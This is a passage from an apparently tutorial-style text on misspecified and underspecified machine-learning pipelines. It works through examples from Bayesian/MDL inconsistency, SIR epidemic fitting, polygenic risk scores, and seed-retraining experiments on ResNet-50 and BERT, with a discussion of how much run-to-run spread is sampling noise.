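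Weighting has a drawback when the model class is correctly specified, because it makes the fit depend heavily on a few examples and its guarantee is no better than that of plain maximum likelihood. For misspecified classes, Ge and colleagues proved that plain maximum likelihood can choose the wrong member while the weighted version finds the right one. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a limit on the size of the weights. They also showed that no method does much better than weighting on some specially constructed misspecified problems.

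### Bayesian learning that settles on the wrong member

Bayesian learning assigns each member of the class a probability before any data arrive, called the *prior*. Multiplying each prior probability by the member's likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the *posterior*. Statisticians have generally expected the posterior to concentrate on the closest member of a misspecified class, much as maximum likelihood does. Some theorems show this, but they need stronger conditions than the theorems for correctly specified classes.

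Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, constructed a problem in which this never happens, however much data there is. Their model class is an infinite list of classifiers, each of which returns its own yes-or-no feature. The first classifier is wrong on, say, 20 per cent of examples. Each of the others gets every "easy" example right and guesses on the "hard" ones, which make up 60 per cent of the total, so it is wrong on 30 per cent.

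In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. Any given bad classifier will get about half of those right by chance. But the list is endless, and somewhere around the first $2^{600}$ entries there will be a classifier that gets all 600 right by luck and so makes no training errors. *Minimum description length* (MDL), a method closely related to Bayesian learning, chooses the classifier that needs the fewest bits to identify it and list its training errors. Under one of the priors that Grünwald and Langford consider, identifying the lucky classifier takes about 620 bits, and there are no errors to list. The good classifier takes very few bits to identify, but listing its 200 errors takes about 717. MDL therefore chooses the lucky classifier, which is wrong on 30 per cent of new examples. With ten times as many examples, both totals are about ten times as large, and MDL again chooses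 a lucky classifier, this time from further down the list.

When the best error rate is 20 per cent, versions of this construction can keep MDL's error rate at any level up to about 36 per cent. The same is true of the single classifier with the highest posterior probability. For the full Bayesian method, in which all the classifiers vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities, Grünwald and Langford proved only that the error rate can stay at almost 25.9 per cent, but they strongly suspect it can be as high as for the other two methods.

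In the version for the full Bayesian method, 40 per cent of examples are hard, and every classifier, including the good one, has an error rate of one half on them. The good classifier is always right on the easy examples. The likelihood, however, assumes that a classifier has the same error rate on all examples. Grünwald and Langford describe using a single rate as the standard way to turn classifiers into probability models.

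The data were good enough to find the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford proved that another simple method, which minimises the training error rate plus a penalty for improbable classifiers, gets arbitrarily close to the best error rate with enough data. In the example with 1,000 records, this total would be about 0.26 for the good classifier and about 0.47 for the lucky one. A held-out test would also have exposed the lucky classifier, because its luck doesn't extend to new examples.

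An infinite list of classifiers, each with its own private feature, would be unusual in practice, and a later review, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), calls the models "quite artificial". In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) therefore looked for the same failure in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, a coin toss decides each example. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The right curve is the flat line $y=0$, which belongs to the class of polynomials they fitted. The only mistake in the model is the assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere.

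With 100 examples, about 50 of them at the origin, the averaged Bayesian prediction was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. The points at the origin caused this, even though they lie on the curve the method should have found. When the researchers trained the same method without those points, it performed very well.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the label depended on only four inputs out of either 50 or 100, and half of the examples were again all zeros. The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs. It eventually recovered, but needed many more examples with 100 inputs than with 50. When the noise really was constant, the extra 50 inputs made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen think the posterior would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, but their only evidence is an extrapolation from simulations. They call their data "evilly chosen" and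 leave open how often real data behave this way.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, so that each example has less weight relative to the prior. They call the power the *learning rate* and choose it by testing how well each candidate value predicts the next example from the earlier ones. In the polynomial experiment, the chosen value was about 0.4. With this change, the method needed about twice as many examples as it would with constant noise, as one would expect when half of the examples carry almost no information.

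### Whether flexible networks make this obsolete

A large neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions and could easily fit the parabola. Ge and colleagues therefore argue that modern applications are "approximately" correctly specified, which would make plain maximum likelihood enough for them too.

Some evidence supports this. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which models with more parameters than they need held up better under covariate shift. It also describes experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which importance weights affected a neural network early in training, but the effect faded once the network separated the classes. This is to be expected, because a network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a total loss close to zero whatever the weights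 are. But the fading effect doesn't show that the unweighted network is right about the new inputs, since it may only mean that weighting can no longer correct the network.

Gogolashvili and colleagues also show that flexible classes can be misspecified. For example, a class of smooth functions doesn't contain a function with a sudden jump. They analysed kernel ridge regression, which covers everything from straight lines to very flexible curves. When the class doesn't contain the true function, the method finds the best approximation for the training inputs, as with the line, and needs importance weights to find the best one for the inputs in use. A richer class narrows the gap, so the objection is largely right on this point as long as the network is large and there are plenty of examples.

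Enlarging the model class helps much less when the assumption about noise is wrong. Both of Grünwald and van Ommen's classes contained the right function, and the larger one did worse. Noisy labels raise the same difficulty. Suppose annotators call 60 per cent of the deer in tall grass "horse". A perfectly flexible network with unlimited examples will return a 60 per cent probability of "horse" for such photographs. This is correct as a model of what annotators write. It is wrong only when someone reads it as the probability that the animal is a horse, and a bigger network would not prevent that error.

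The choice of loss also affects the result. In the regression experiments, the averaged Bayesian prediction can have a *better* log-loss than any single member of the class, including the one with the right curve. An average of many wiggly curves can behave like a model with little noise at the origin and more elsewhere, which no single member can do. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that this success with the log-loss causes the poor squared error. They also considered ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the coefficients small, and used cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test over several splits of the data, to choose how small. This works when the score is squared error but not when it is log-loss, even with more splits.

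Finally, data is always limited. The class of all polynomials up to degree ten includes the parabola, but it also includes $x^2+0.01x^{10}$. Between 0 and 1, this polynomial's mean squared error is about 0.000005, roughly a thousandth of the straight line's. Between 1 and 2, its error is about 10, more than seven times the line's, and at $x=2$ it returns 14.24 instead of 4. If the labels carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even 2,000 examples between 0 and 1 would separate this polynomial from the true parabola by only about one standard error. The class is correctly specified, but the data give little reason to choose one curve over the other, so the choice may depend on some other part of the pipeline.

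## Underspecification: when many models fit equally well

The true parabola and $x^2+0.01x^{10}$ have almost the same held-out score between 0 and 1 but diverge beyond that range. A pipeline is *underspecified* when it could return many distinct predictors with equally good held-out scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes this as a key reason why models that test well behave badly in use, and distinguishes it from the cause researchers usually blamed, a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use.

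### The argument

The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. The pipeline could return many predictors with nearly the same held-out risk.
2. These predictors have different inductive biases built into them. They use the inputs in different ways, so they behave differently on inputs unlike the test set.
3. The pipeline compares predictors only by their held-out scores.
4. The held-out score therefore can't settle which of them the pipeline returns, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed settle it instead.
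5. A predictor that would behave well in use may be among them without being the one returned.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and whether they are true depends on the pipeline. With a million examples instead of 2,000, for instance, the two polynomials would be more than 20 standard errors apart, and premise 1 would be false for that pair. Premise 3 describes a common practice, which you can check by looking at how the engineers chose the final model.

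Only the first half of step 4 follows by logic alone, because a learner may have a strong preference unrelated to the score. One that tries low-degree polynomials first would return $x^2$ every time, which happens to be right here. To conclude that the outcome is arbitrary, we also need evidence that the pipeline's preferences are weak, as McCoy and colleagues suspected of BERT's. Step 5 uses the word "may" because the premises don't guarantee that a good predictor exists.

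D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. On this account, a pipeline is underspecified only relative to some requirement. If nobody will use the polynomial beyond $x=1$, it doesn't matter in practice which of the two the engineer gets.

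### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The simplest example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* comes from epidemiology. The SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible to an infection, people who are infected, and people who have recovered or died. If $S$ and $I$ are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the model is

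$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. The researchers simulated an epidemic from these equations and then fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early infections. Because the data came exactly from the model, misspecification can't explain a bad forecast.

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S$ is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

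$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac1D\right)I.$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and the early counts determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta=0.2$ and $D=10$ grows at $0.2-0.1=0.1$ a day, and so does one with $\beta=0.6$ and $D=2$, because $0.6-0.5=0.1$.

To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

$$\frac{dI}{dS}=-1+\frac{1}{\beta D S}.$$

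Starting from $S=1$ and $I=0$, this gives $I=1-S+\ln S/(\beta D)$. Infections stop rising when $S=1/(\beta D)$. Epidemiologists write $R_0$ for $\beta D$, the average number of people that one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The peak is therefore

$$I_{\max}=1-\frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

| | $\beta=0.2$, $D=10$ | $\beta=0.6$, $D=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $R_0$ | 2 | 1.2 |
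| Infected at the peak | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| Infected in the whole epidemic | 80% | 31% |

A hospital planning for one of these epidemics would be badly unprepared for the other. Holding out some of the early days as a test set wouldn't tell the two curves apart, since both pass through those days too. The fitting procedure starts from a guess at $D$ and improves the fit step by step. When the researchers changed the starting guess, the same data produced widely different forecasts.

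Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, write the peak in terms of the growth rate $r$. If everyone is susceptible at the start, then $R_0=1+rD$ and

$$I_{\max}=\frac{rD-\ln(1+rD)}{1+rD}.$$

Once the growth rate is known, the peak depends only on $D$, the quantity that the early counts don't supply.

The growth rates of the two epidemics gradually diverge. When one person in 1,000 is infected, the rate has fallen to about 0.0996 a day in the first epidemic and 0.0964 in the second, because more people have already had the second disease. A forecaster with exact counts could in principle detect the difference and work out both parameters, but real counts are far too noisy for that.

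Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this noise by simulating an epidemic in a city of ten million with $R_0=3$, adding noise to the daily cases, and fitting the model by maximum likelihood. They repeated this 1,000 times. Each run had a single best fit, but across runs the estimates lay along a line on which $\beta-1/D$ was nearly constant, and the estimated $R_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The data ran until more than half the population had been infected. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day, so the range would be narrower with better records. The researchers also derived why the estimates spread out in this direction. Raising $\beta$ and $1/D$ by the same amount changes the epidemic's course before its peak less than almost any other change of the same size.

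Even data from a complete outbreak may not determine the model's parameters. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, fitted the model to New York City's wave of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. People were infectious for 2.9 days in one fit, with $R_0$ at about 1.5, and for 25.6 days in another, with $R_0$ at about 5.5. The two curves nearly coincide, and their relative errors are 6.4 and 5.9 per cent. The unknown fraction of infections that became reported cases gave these fits extra freedom, and a real outbreak doesn't follow the SIR equations exactly. The usual remedy is to add information from other sources, such as contact tracing that measures how long people stay infectious.

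Forecasters faced this problem in England in December 2021. According to Keeling and Dyson, the early data showed clearly that Omicron was growing faster than its predecessor, Delta, but not how severe it was or how quickly one case led to the next. One team's projections for the peak ranged from 1,500 hospital admissions a day, with strict controls and a fifth of Delta's severity, to 25,000, with limited controls and the same severity as Delta. Underspecification accounts for only part of that range. The rest depended on what the government and the public would do next, which could not be determined from past cases.

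### Networks with unrelated errors

For an example closer to neural networks than the two-parameter SIR model, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues analysed a *random-feature model*, a two-layer network in which the first layer stays at its random starting values and training adjusts only the second. When two such networks are very large and are trained on the same data with different random first layers, they have practically equal risk on the training distribution. Their errors, however, are nearly *orthogonal*, meaning that one network's error on an input is almost uncorrelated with the other's. They showed that a shift in the inputs can triple one network's risk and barely change the other's.

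A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs have many independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and each model's error is a weighted sum of the coordinates, $u\cdot x$ for one model and $v\cdot x$ for the other. Their mean squared errors are $|u|^2$ and $|v|^2$, and suppose these are equal. If the mean of the inputs moves by a vector $\Delta$, the mean squared error of the first model becomes

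$$|u|^2+(u\cdot\Delta)^2.$$

If $\Delta$ points in the same direction as $u$ and has length $\sqrt2$, this is $3|u|^2$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, then $v\cdot\Delta=0$ and the second model's error doesn't change. With 1,000 coordinates, a typical input lies about 32 units from the mean, so a shift of 1.4 units would be hard to see in any single input.

Somebody has to aim this shift at one model. A shift of the same length in a random direction would raise either model's error by about 0.2 per cent on average. The result therefore proves that two equally good models can have different weak points, but it takes evidence from real shifts to show that ordinary changes in the data will expose them.

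### A thousand genetic risk scores

The third example uses such a shift. A *polygenic risk score* predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so within one population many variants carry almost the same information. Geneticists therefore group variants into clusters and keep one from each. Any variant in a cluster works about equally well in the population that supplied the data. In another population the variants may be correlated differently, so the one that was kept may no longer be a good proxy for the one that affects the trait.

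D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives. The scores performed similarly on a British test set, but their performance varied much more on a test set of participants classed as "non-British". In the 2020 preprint of the paper, the rank correlation between performance on the two sets was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With 1,000 scores, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.03, so the relation is probably real but very weak.

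One of the 1,000 scores used a standard rule for choosing the representatives. It did slightly better than most of the others on the British test set, but no better on the other test set.

This is stronger evidence than the random-feature result because nobody designed the shift to hurt a particular score. But a geneticist would normally apply the standard rule instead of picking representatives at random, so the experiment shows how many good scores exist but doesn't measure how often different ones are used in clinics. Since most people in UK Biobank are British, the other test set was also probably smaller. If so, sampling noise would widen the spread there and weaken the correlation.

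### Other faults that look similar

Misspecification concerns what the model class contains, and underspecification concerns whether the pipeline has a basis for choosing within it. Either can occur without the other:

| Does the class contain the truth? | Do the data determine the predictor? | Example | Result of refitting from another starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A quadratic fitted to a parabola, with many varied examples and little noise | The same correct curve |
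| Yes | No | The SIR model fitted to the first weeks of an epidemic | Different forecasts, of which at most one is right |
| No | Yes | A straight line fitted to a parabola between 0 and 1 | The same line, wrong beyond 1 |
| No | No | An "or" rule for flu when any two symptoms together indicate it, and everyone in the records who ticked box 2 also ticked box 5 | "Box 2" one time and "box 5" another, both wrong |

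*Structural conflict* is a different problem, and it can occur in any row of the table. It arises when the best predictor on the training distribution relies on a relation that does not hold where the model is used. Suppose the nurse at a clinic's reception gives a mask to anyone she suspects of having flu and records this by ticking a box on the form. A rule that uses this box is right for 95 per cent of held-out patients, while the best rule based on symptoms alone is right for 88 per cent. At a second clinic, where nobody hands out masks, the box is always empty and the first rule never finds a case. A pipeline that works perfectly will still reliably choose this wrong rule, because it has the higher held-out score.

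Suppose the symptoms alone also gave 95 per cent. The held-out score would no longer favour the mask, and some runs of the pipeline might use the mask while others used the symptoms. A rule based on the symptoms would work at both sites with no loss of accuracy, but the clinic would get one only by chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls underspecification a distinct failure mode because of cases like this.

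People also confuse underspecification with *overparameterisation*, which means having more adjustable weights than training examples. The two often occur together, because when there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights usually fit the examples perfectly, as in the random-feature model. But the SIR model is underspecified even with only two parameters and weeks of data, and an overparameterised pipeline can give the same result on every run. For example, if a linear model with 1,000 weights is trained on 100 examples by gradient descent on the squared error, and every weight starts at zero, training always reaches the solution with the smallest weights, even though many other settings fit equally well.

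Finally, two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways. Underspecification requires predictors that give different answers on at least some inputs, so these reorderings don't count as examples of it.

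### What retraining can reveal

An engineer can look for underspecification by running the same pipeline several times with different seeds and comparing the predictors on a *stress test*, an evaluation of a required behaviour that the held-out score doesn't measure. Underspecification produces faults that vary from run to run, whereas misspecification and structural conflict tend to produce the same fault in every run. For example, each new rule would rely on the mask.

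Both patterns can occur together. The 100 copies of BERT differed widely on the swapped sentence pairs, so the pipeline did not determine this behaviour. But even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing, so the copies probably also shared a weakness, which choosing the best seed would not have removed.

Runs can agree even when a pipeline is underspecified, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. The linear model that starts from zero gives the same answer every time, no matter how many others fit equally well. Rerunning the standard rule for choosing genetic representatives on the same data also produces the same score. The scores varied only when the researchers changed a step that most people would regard as routine data preparation. An engineer who varies only the seed will therefore tend to underestimate how underspecified the pipeline is.

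Equally capable runs can disagree simply because the stress test is small. With only 50 items, the measured accuracy of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the runs' scores can differ quite a lot. A wide spread also doesn't prove that one of the runs is good, since every run in the last row of the table returns a wrong rule.

### Whether the idea is new

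Statisticians have long studied *identifiability*, the question of whether data can determine a model's parameters. Underspecification overlaps with a lack of identifiability, but the two differ. In the epidemic example, the SIR model is *structurally identifiable*, which means that data without noise would determine $\beta$ and $D$. Melikechi and colleagues found that it often isn't *practically identifiable*, because noisy data are consistent with a wide range of values. Underspecification includes both structural and practical failures of identifiability, but not those that leave predictions unchanged. For example, the weights of a network with interchangeable hidden units are not identifiable, but every arrangement of those units makes the same predictions.

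D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, calls the relation to identification in causal inference an "inexact analogy". Several predictive functions can score equally well, much as several causal explanations can be compatible with the same observed data. He uses the analogy to argue against averaging many models, a popular remedy. Averaging often improves ordinary test scores and stabilizes predictions, but an average of contradictory explanations is rarely correct. For instance, averaging the two epidemic forecasts gives a peak of about 8 per cent, which is badly wrong for either epidemic.

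Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, treats *partial identification*, in which the data narrow a quantity to a range, as a special case of having many equally good models. In this case, the models fit exactly equally well, and more data of the same kind can never distinguish them. This classification works only if we count two models as different when they make the same predictions but give different explanations. An economist who wants to know the effect of a policy would count them as different, but an engineer who only needs predictions might not.

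His classification is more useful than asking which idea contains the other, because it connects each cause with a remedy. Statistical causes, such as small samples and noise, fade as data accumulate, as in the example of the two polynomials. Structural causes are features of the learning problem, such as an unrecorded variable, and they remain however much data of the same kind arrives. If patients always tick boxes 2 and 5 together, only a different sort of patient or a new question on the form will help. Procedural causes come from how people build the model, including random starting weights and the choice of when to stop training, and a better procedure may remove them.

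The second criticism is that underspecification restates the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of many different models with about the same error rate. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after a film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a crime. D'Amour largely concedes the point. He describes his own project as a large study of Rashomon effects, and says he realised only after finishing it that Breiman's paper contained a small version of the same experiment.

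D'Amour presents the evidence about consequences as his new contribution. Breiman used the effect to warn scientists against drawing conclusions from one simple model that fits. D'Amour argues that it also matters when a model is only meant to automate a task rather than explain anything, because users still need it to work with a new camera or to ignore a patient's sex where that is irrelevant. He thinks more accurate models have ended up with more room to differ, because researchers gained accuracy by searching ever larger classes of models, though one might have hoped that predicting nature well would force a model to work as nature does. His team's experiments with deep networks support the claim that such differences occur in practical systems. As a concept, underspecification adds little to Breiman's idea, but that doesn't weaken the empirical claim.

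### How equal is equal?

Two models rarely have exactly the same risk, so researchers have to choose a tolerance, the largest difference in risk at which models still count as equally good. If the tolerance is zero, there may be only one best model and no underspecification, but at ten percentage points almost any pipeline will count as underspecified. A critic can therefore say that underspecification depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses.

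One reasonable threshold for saying that models fit equally well is the held-out test's sampling error, because an engineer can't reliably rank models whose true accuracies differ by less than that. But a large enough test set can detect differences too small to matter, so the tolerance should also depend on what is at stake. A clinic would gladly give up 0.1 points of held-out accuracy for a model that is 20 points more accurate in its second building.

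For the genetic scores, a stricter tolerance would do little to solve the problem. Their results on the British test set and the other set have a rank correlation of only 0.135, so the scores that do best on the first are rarely the best on the second. If the two sets of results follow a roughly bell-shaped pattern, the top tenth of genetic scores on the British test set would land on average at about the 57th percentile on the other set, compared with the 50th for genetic scores picked at random.

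That reply holds only for models whose held-out scores are close. A genetic score that failed on the British test set, for example, would be a poor choice for anyone. Small differences in score are partly noise, so they would predict little even if held-out accuracy were a good guide over a wider range.

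## Experiments with identically trained models

For most of the experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the researchers trained the same deep network many times and looked for differences that the held-out score did not show. Each training run uses different random numbers, which is enough to make the resulting networks differ. To get 1,000 different genetic risk scores, however, the researchers had to vary a step in the data preparation.

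### The retraining protocol

Researchers usually change only the random seed between runs. If a full run costs too much, they start from a network already trained on a large dataset and repeat only the *fine-tuning*, the shorter second stage that adapts it to a task. They check that the models' scores on held-out data are nearly equal, then run the same stress tests on every model.

The spread in stress-test results should meet three conditions. It should be large compared with the spread in held-out scores, or the seed hardly matters. The held-out scores should not predict the stress-test results, since otherwise an engineer could pick the best run with the data already at hand. The spread should also be systematic, meaning that it arises because the runs treat the inputs differently and not because the test is too small to measure them well.

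The team used three kinds of stress test. A *stratified* test divides an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares a model's scores across them. A *shifted* test uses inputs from another distribution, which researchers create by altering the old inputs or collecting new ones. A *contrastive* test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a researcher might replace "he" with "she" in a sentence about a surgeon. If the model links the new pronoun to somebody else, it has used gender to decide who the pronoun refers to. A contrastive test can show what a model relies on in a single example, whereas a shifted test gives only an average score.

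### Blurred and pixelated photographs

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. In the 2020 preprint, their average accuracy on the test photographs was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, small enough that an engineer would call the copies interchangeable. When the same photographs were heavily pixelated, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on the clean photographs and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones.

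The copies also differed on the clean photographs. On average, two of them gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ImageNet test, or about 8,000 of its 50,000 photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects photographed from odd angles and in odd places, they disagreed 51 per cent of the time. Disagreement rose partly because ObjectNet is harder. With so many classes to choose from, two models that are both wrong will often give different answers.

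D'Amour and Heller also found that a copy that did well on one kind of image damage did not reliably do well on another, so there may be no generally robust copy among the 50. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT-L, with different seeds, and its accuracy on damaged photographs again varied far more than its held-out score. Every run began from the same weights, pretrained on 300 million images, so the seed could affect only the fine-tuning.

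### Eyes, skin and kidneys

The medical experiments test changes that a clinic would probably encounter, whereas a drop in accuracy on pixelated photographs may not matter to people who take sharp ones.

One pipeline detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. The models were trained on photographs from several types of camera and stress-tested on photographs from a type not used in training. The seed affected performance on the new camera more than the held-out scores would suggest. The preprint also compares the *calibration* of two of these models. Good calibration means, for example, that about 30 per cent of the patients given a 30 per cent chance of disease actually have it. The two models' calibration was almost the same on each of the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. The protocol is designed to find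 systematic differences of this kind, and this one would matter to a doctor deciding which patients to refer.

The team used a stratified test on a second pipeline, which identifies skin conditions from photographs, to compare accuracy across skin types. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed. Accuracy varied more within some skin types, but for others sampling noise could explain the spread. D'Amour and Heller add that people trained by dermatologists, but without medical degrees, had estimated the skin types from old photographs and may have got some wrong. Such mistakes put patients in the wrong group, which tends to make the groups look more alike than they are.

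The third pipeline predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from electronic health records. Blood results in these records describe the patient's body. Other entries, such as the time of day and the choice of tests, reflect how the hospital works. These also help predict the injury, because a doctor who suspects kidney trouble orders more tests. The team varied a detail of the network's design as well as the seed, and found that equally good models relied on the two kinds of data to different degrees. A model that relies heavily on doctors' habits resembles the flu rule that used the nurse's mask box. It could fail in a hospital that orders tests on a different schedule, even if kidney injury develops the same way there.

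D'Amour and Heller report substantial variation in every field where they ran this experiment. However, they chose the fields themselves and picked stress tests that probe known weaknesses. Their results show that such variation is easy to find with tests like these, but not how often it would cause trouble in an average deployed system.

### A hundred copies of BERT

A year earlier, McCoy and colleagues had examined one behaviour in more depth, finding that copies of BERT scored between 0 and 66 per cent on sentences with subject and object swapped. Researchers had seen similar spreads before, but mostly in artificial tasks whose designers had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. In one such task that McCoy and colleagues cite, 50 networks all scored above 99 per cent on the ordinary test, but their scores on the hardest new examples ranged from nearly 0 to over 90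 per cent. MNLI, by contrast, is a collection of ordinary English sentences, and its designers did not set out to create such gaps.

The stress test, called HANS, contains 30 kinds of sentence pair, and guessing would score 50 per cent. Some of the pairs test whether a model takes the shortcut of judging by word overlap. Every copy scored at least 93 per cent on pairs where that shortcut gives the right answer, but their scores diverged on five kinds of pair where it gives the wrong one.

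| Kind of pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
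| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The first four rows show underspecification. All 100 copies failed on passives, however, which suggests a shared cause, such as the training data or BERT itself.

On ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on another 526, which together make up 72 per cent of the test. The copies had therefore learned nearly the same thing about typical sentences, but they disagreed about grammar that such sentences rarely test.

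Later work suggests that the better and worse copies had learned different solutions. *Loss* as a function of a network's weights forms a landscape, and training moves downhill in it. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did fairly well on these pairs lay in one basin of the landscape and those that failed lay in another, so grouping the copies by basin essentially matched grouping them by score. There would be no reason to expect this match if the copies differed only by random errors around a common solution.

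McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, and guessed that the copies would differ even more if someone also repeated BERT's original training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports an experiment in which BERT was trained from scratch with five seeds and each result was fine-tuned 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. Contrastive stress tests showed that the models' reliance on the association between gender and occupation varied with the seed, for example when they decided whom a pronoun referred to. A held-out score doesn't reveal this reliance, just as it doesn't reveal reliance on the numbers stamped on the scanned pages.

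These networks are small and old by 2026 standards. The spreads could be much larger or smaller in current language models, which learn from far more text.

### How much of the spread is noise?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured how much of the variation between runs is sampling noise. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. He then split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other half, so their lead on the first was almost entirely sampling noise.

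Jordan's explanation is that fully trained runs make nearly *independent errors*. Photographs differ in difficulty, but knowing that a run got one photograph wrong barely helps to predict whether it got another wrong. For one pair of photographs, 36.2 per cent of runs were right about the first and 60.7 per cent about the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would be right about both, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent.

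If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get photograph $i$ wrong, independent errors give a test score on $n$ photographs the variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for Jordan's runs, and he measured 0.149. From the small excess, he estimated that the runs would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points on an unlimited test set.

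For yes-or-no questions there is an even simpler formula, which needs no retraining at all. Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, so that when a share $q$ of them answer "yes", the true answer is "yes" with probability $q$. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability $q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$. The variance of its result on that question is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. Averaged over a test of $n$ questions, and ignoring the tiny real differences between runs, the variance of the score is therefore

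$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

For an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 questions, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan checked it on 511 yes-or-no tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it fitted the results almost perfectly.

Jordan concludes that retraining a network many times and keeping the best score is usually useless. Among a thousand copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on a paraphrase task, the 15 per cent of seeds with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on a separate test. With BERT-large, the models did differ in quality. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, of which he attributes 2.08 to the models themselves. But fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable, and because an ordinary validation set can pick out the bad runs, this isn't underspecification.

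So a half-point difference between two seeds on a small test set may well be noise. This is only a partial objection to the retraining experiments, though. Jordan found that different runs have almost the same held-out accuracy, even on an unlimited test set, and the argument from underspecification starts from that premise. The argument also depends on the runs differing in some other way.

The formula for independent errors can settle some of these cases without new experiments. No term $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ can exceed one quarter, so noise of this kind can never give a score a standard deviation above $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For 50,000 photographs the limit is 0.22 points. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.11 on the clean photographs, which noise could explain completely, and 2.4 on the pixelated ones, more than ten times the limit. HANS has 1,000 sentence pairs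 of each kind, for which the limit is 1.6 points, and the standard deviation on swapped subjects and objects was 17. (Those 1,000 pairs all follow the same pattern, so they amount to a thorough test of one small piece of grammar. A copy that fails them may be perfectly good at others.)

The medical tests are harder to judge. In a group of 200 patients, noise could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points. The actual amount depends on how many cases the models disagree about, and can be estimated with a *permutation test*. In one version, the researcher makes a table with a row for each patient and a column for each model, and puts a tick where the model was right. Shuffling the entries within each row preserves how many models were right about that patient, but removes any tendency for one model to do better than the others across patients. The researcher repeats this a few thousand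 times to see how often chance alone produces a spread as large as the real one.

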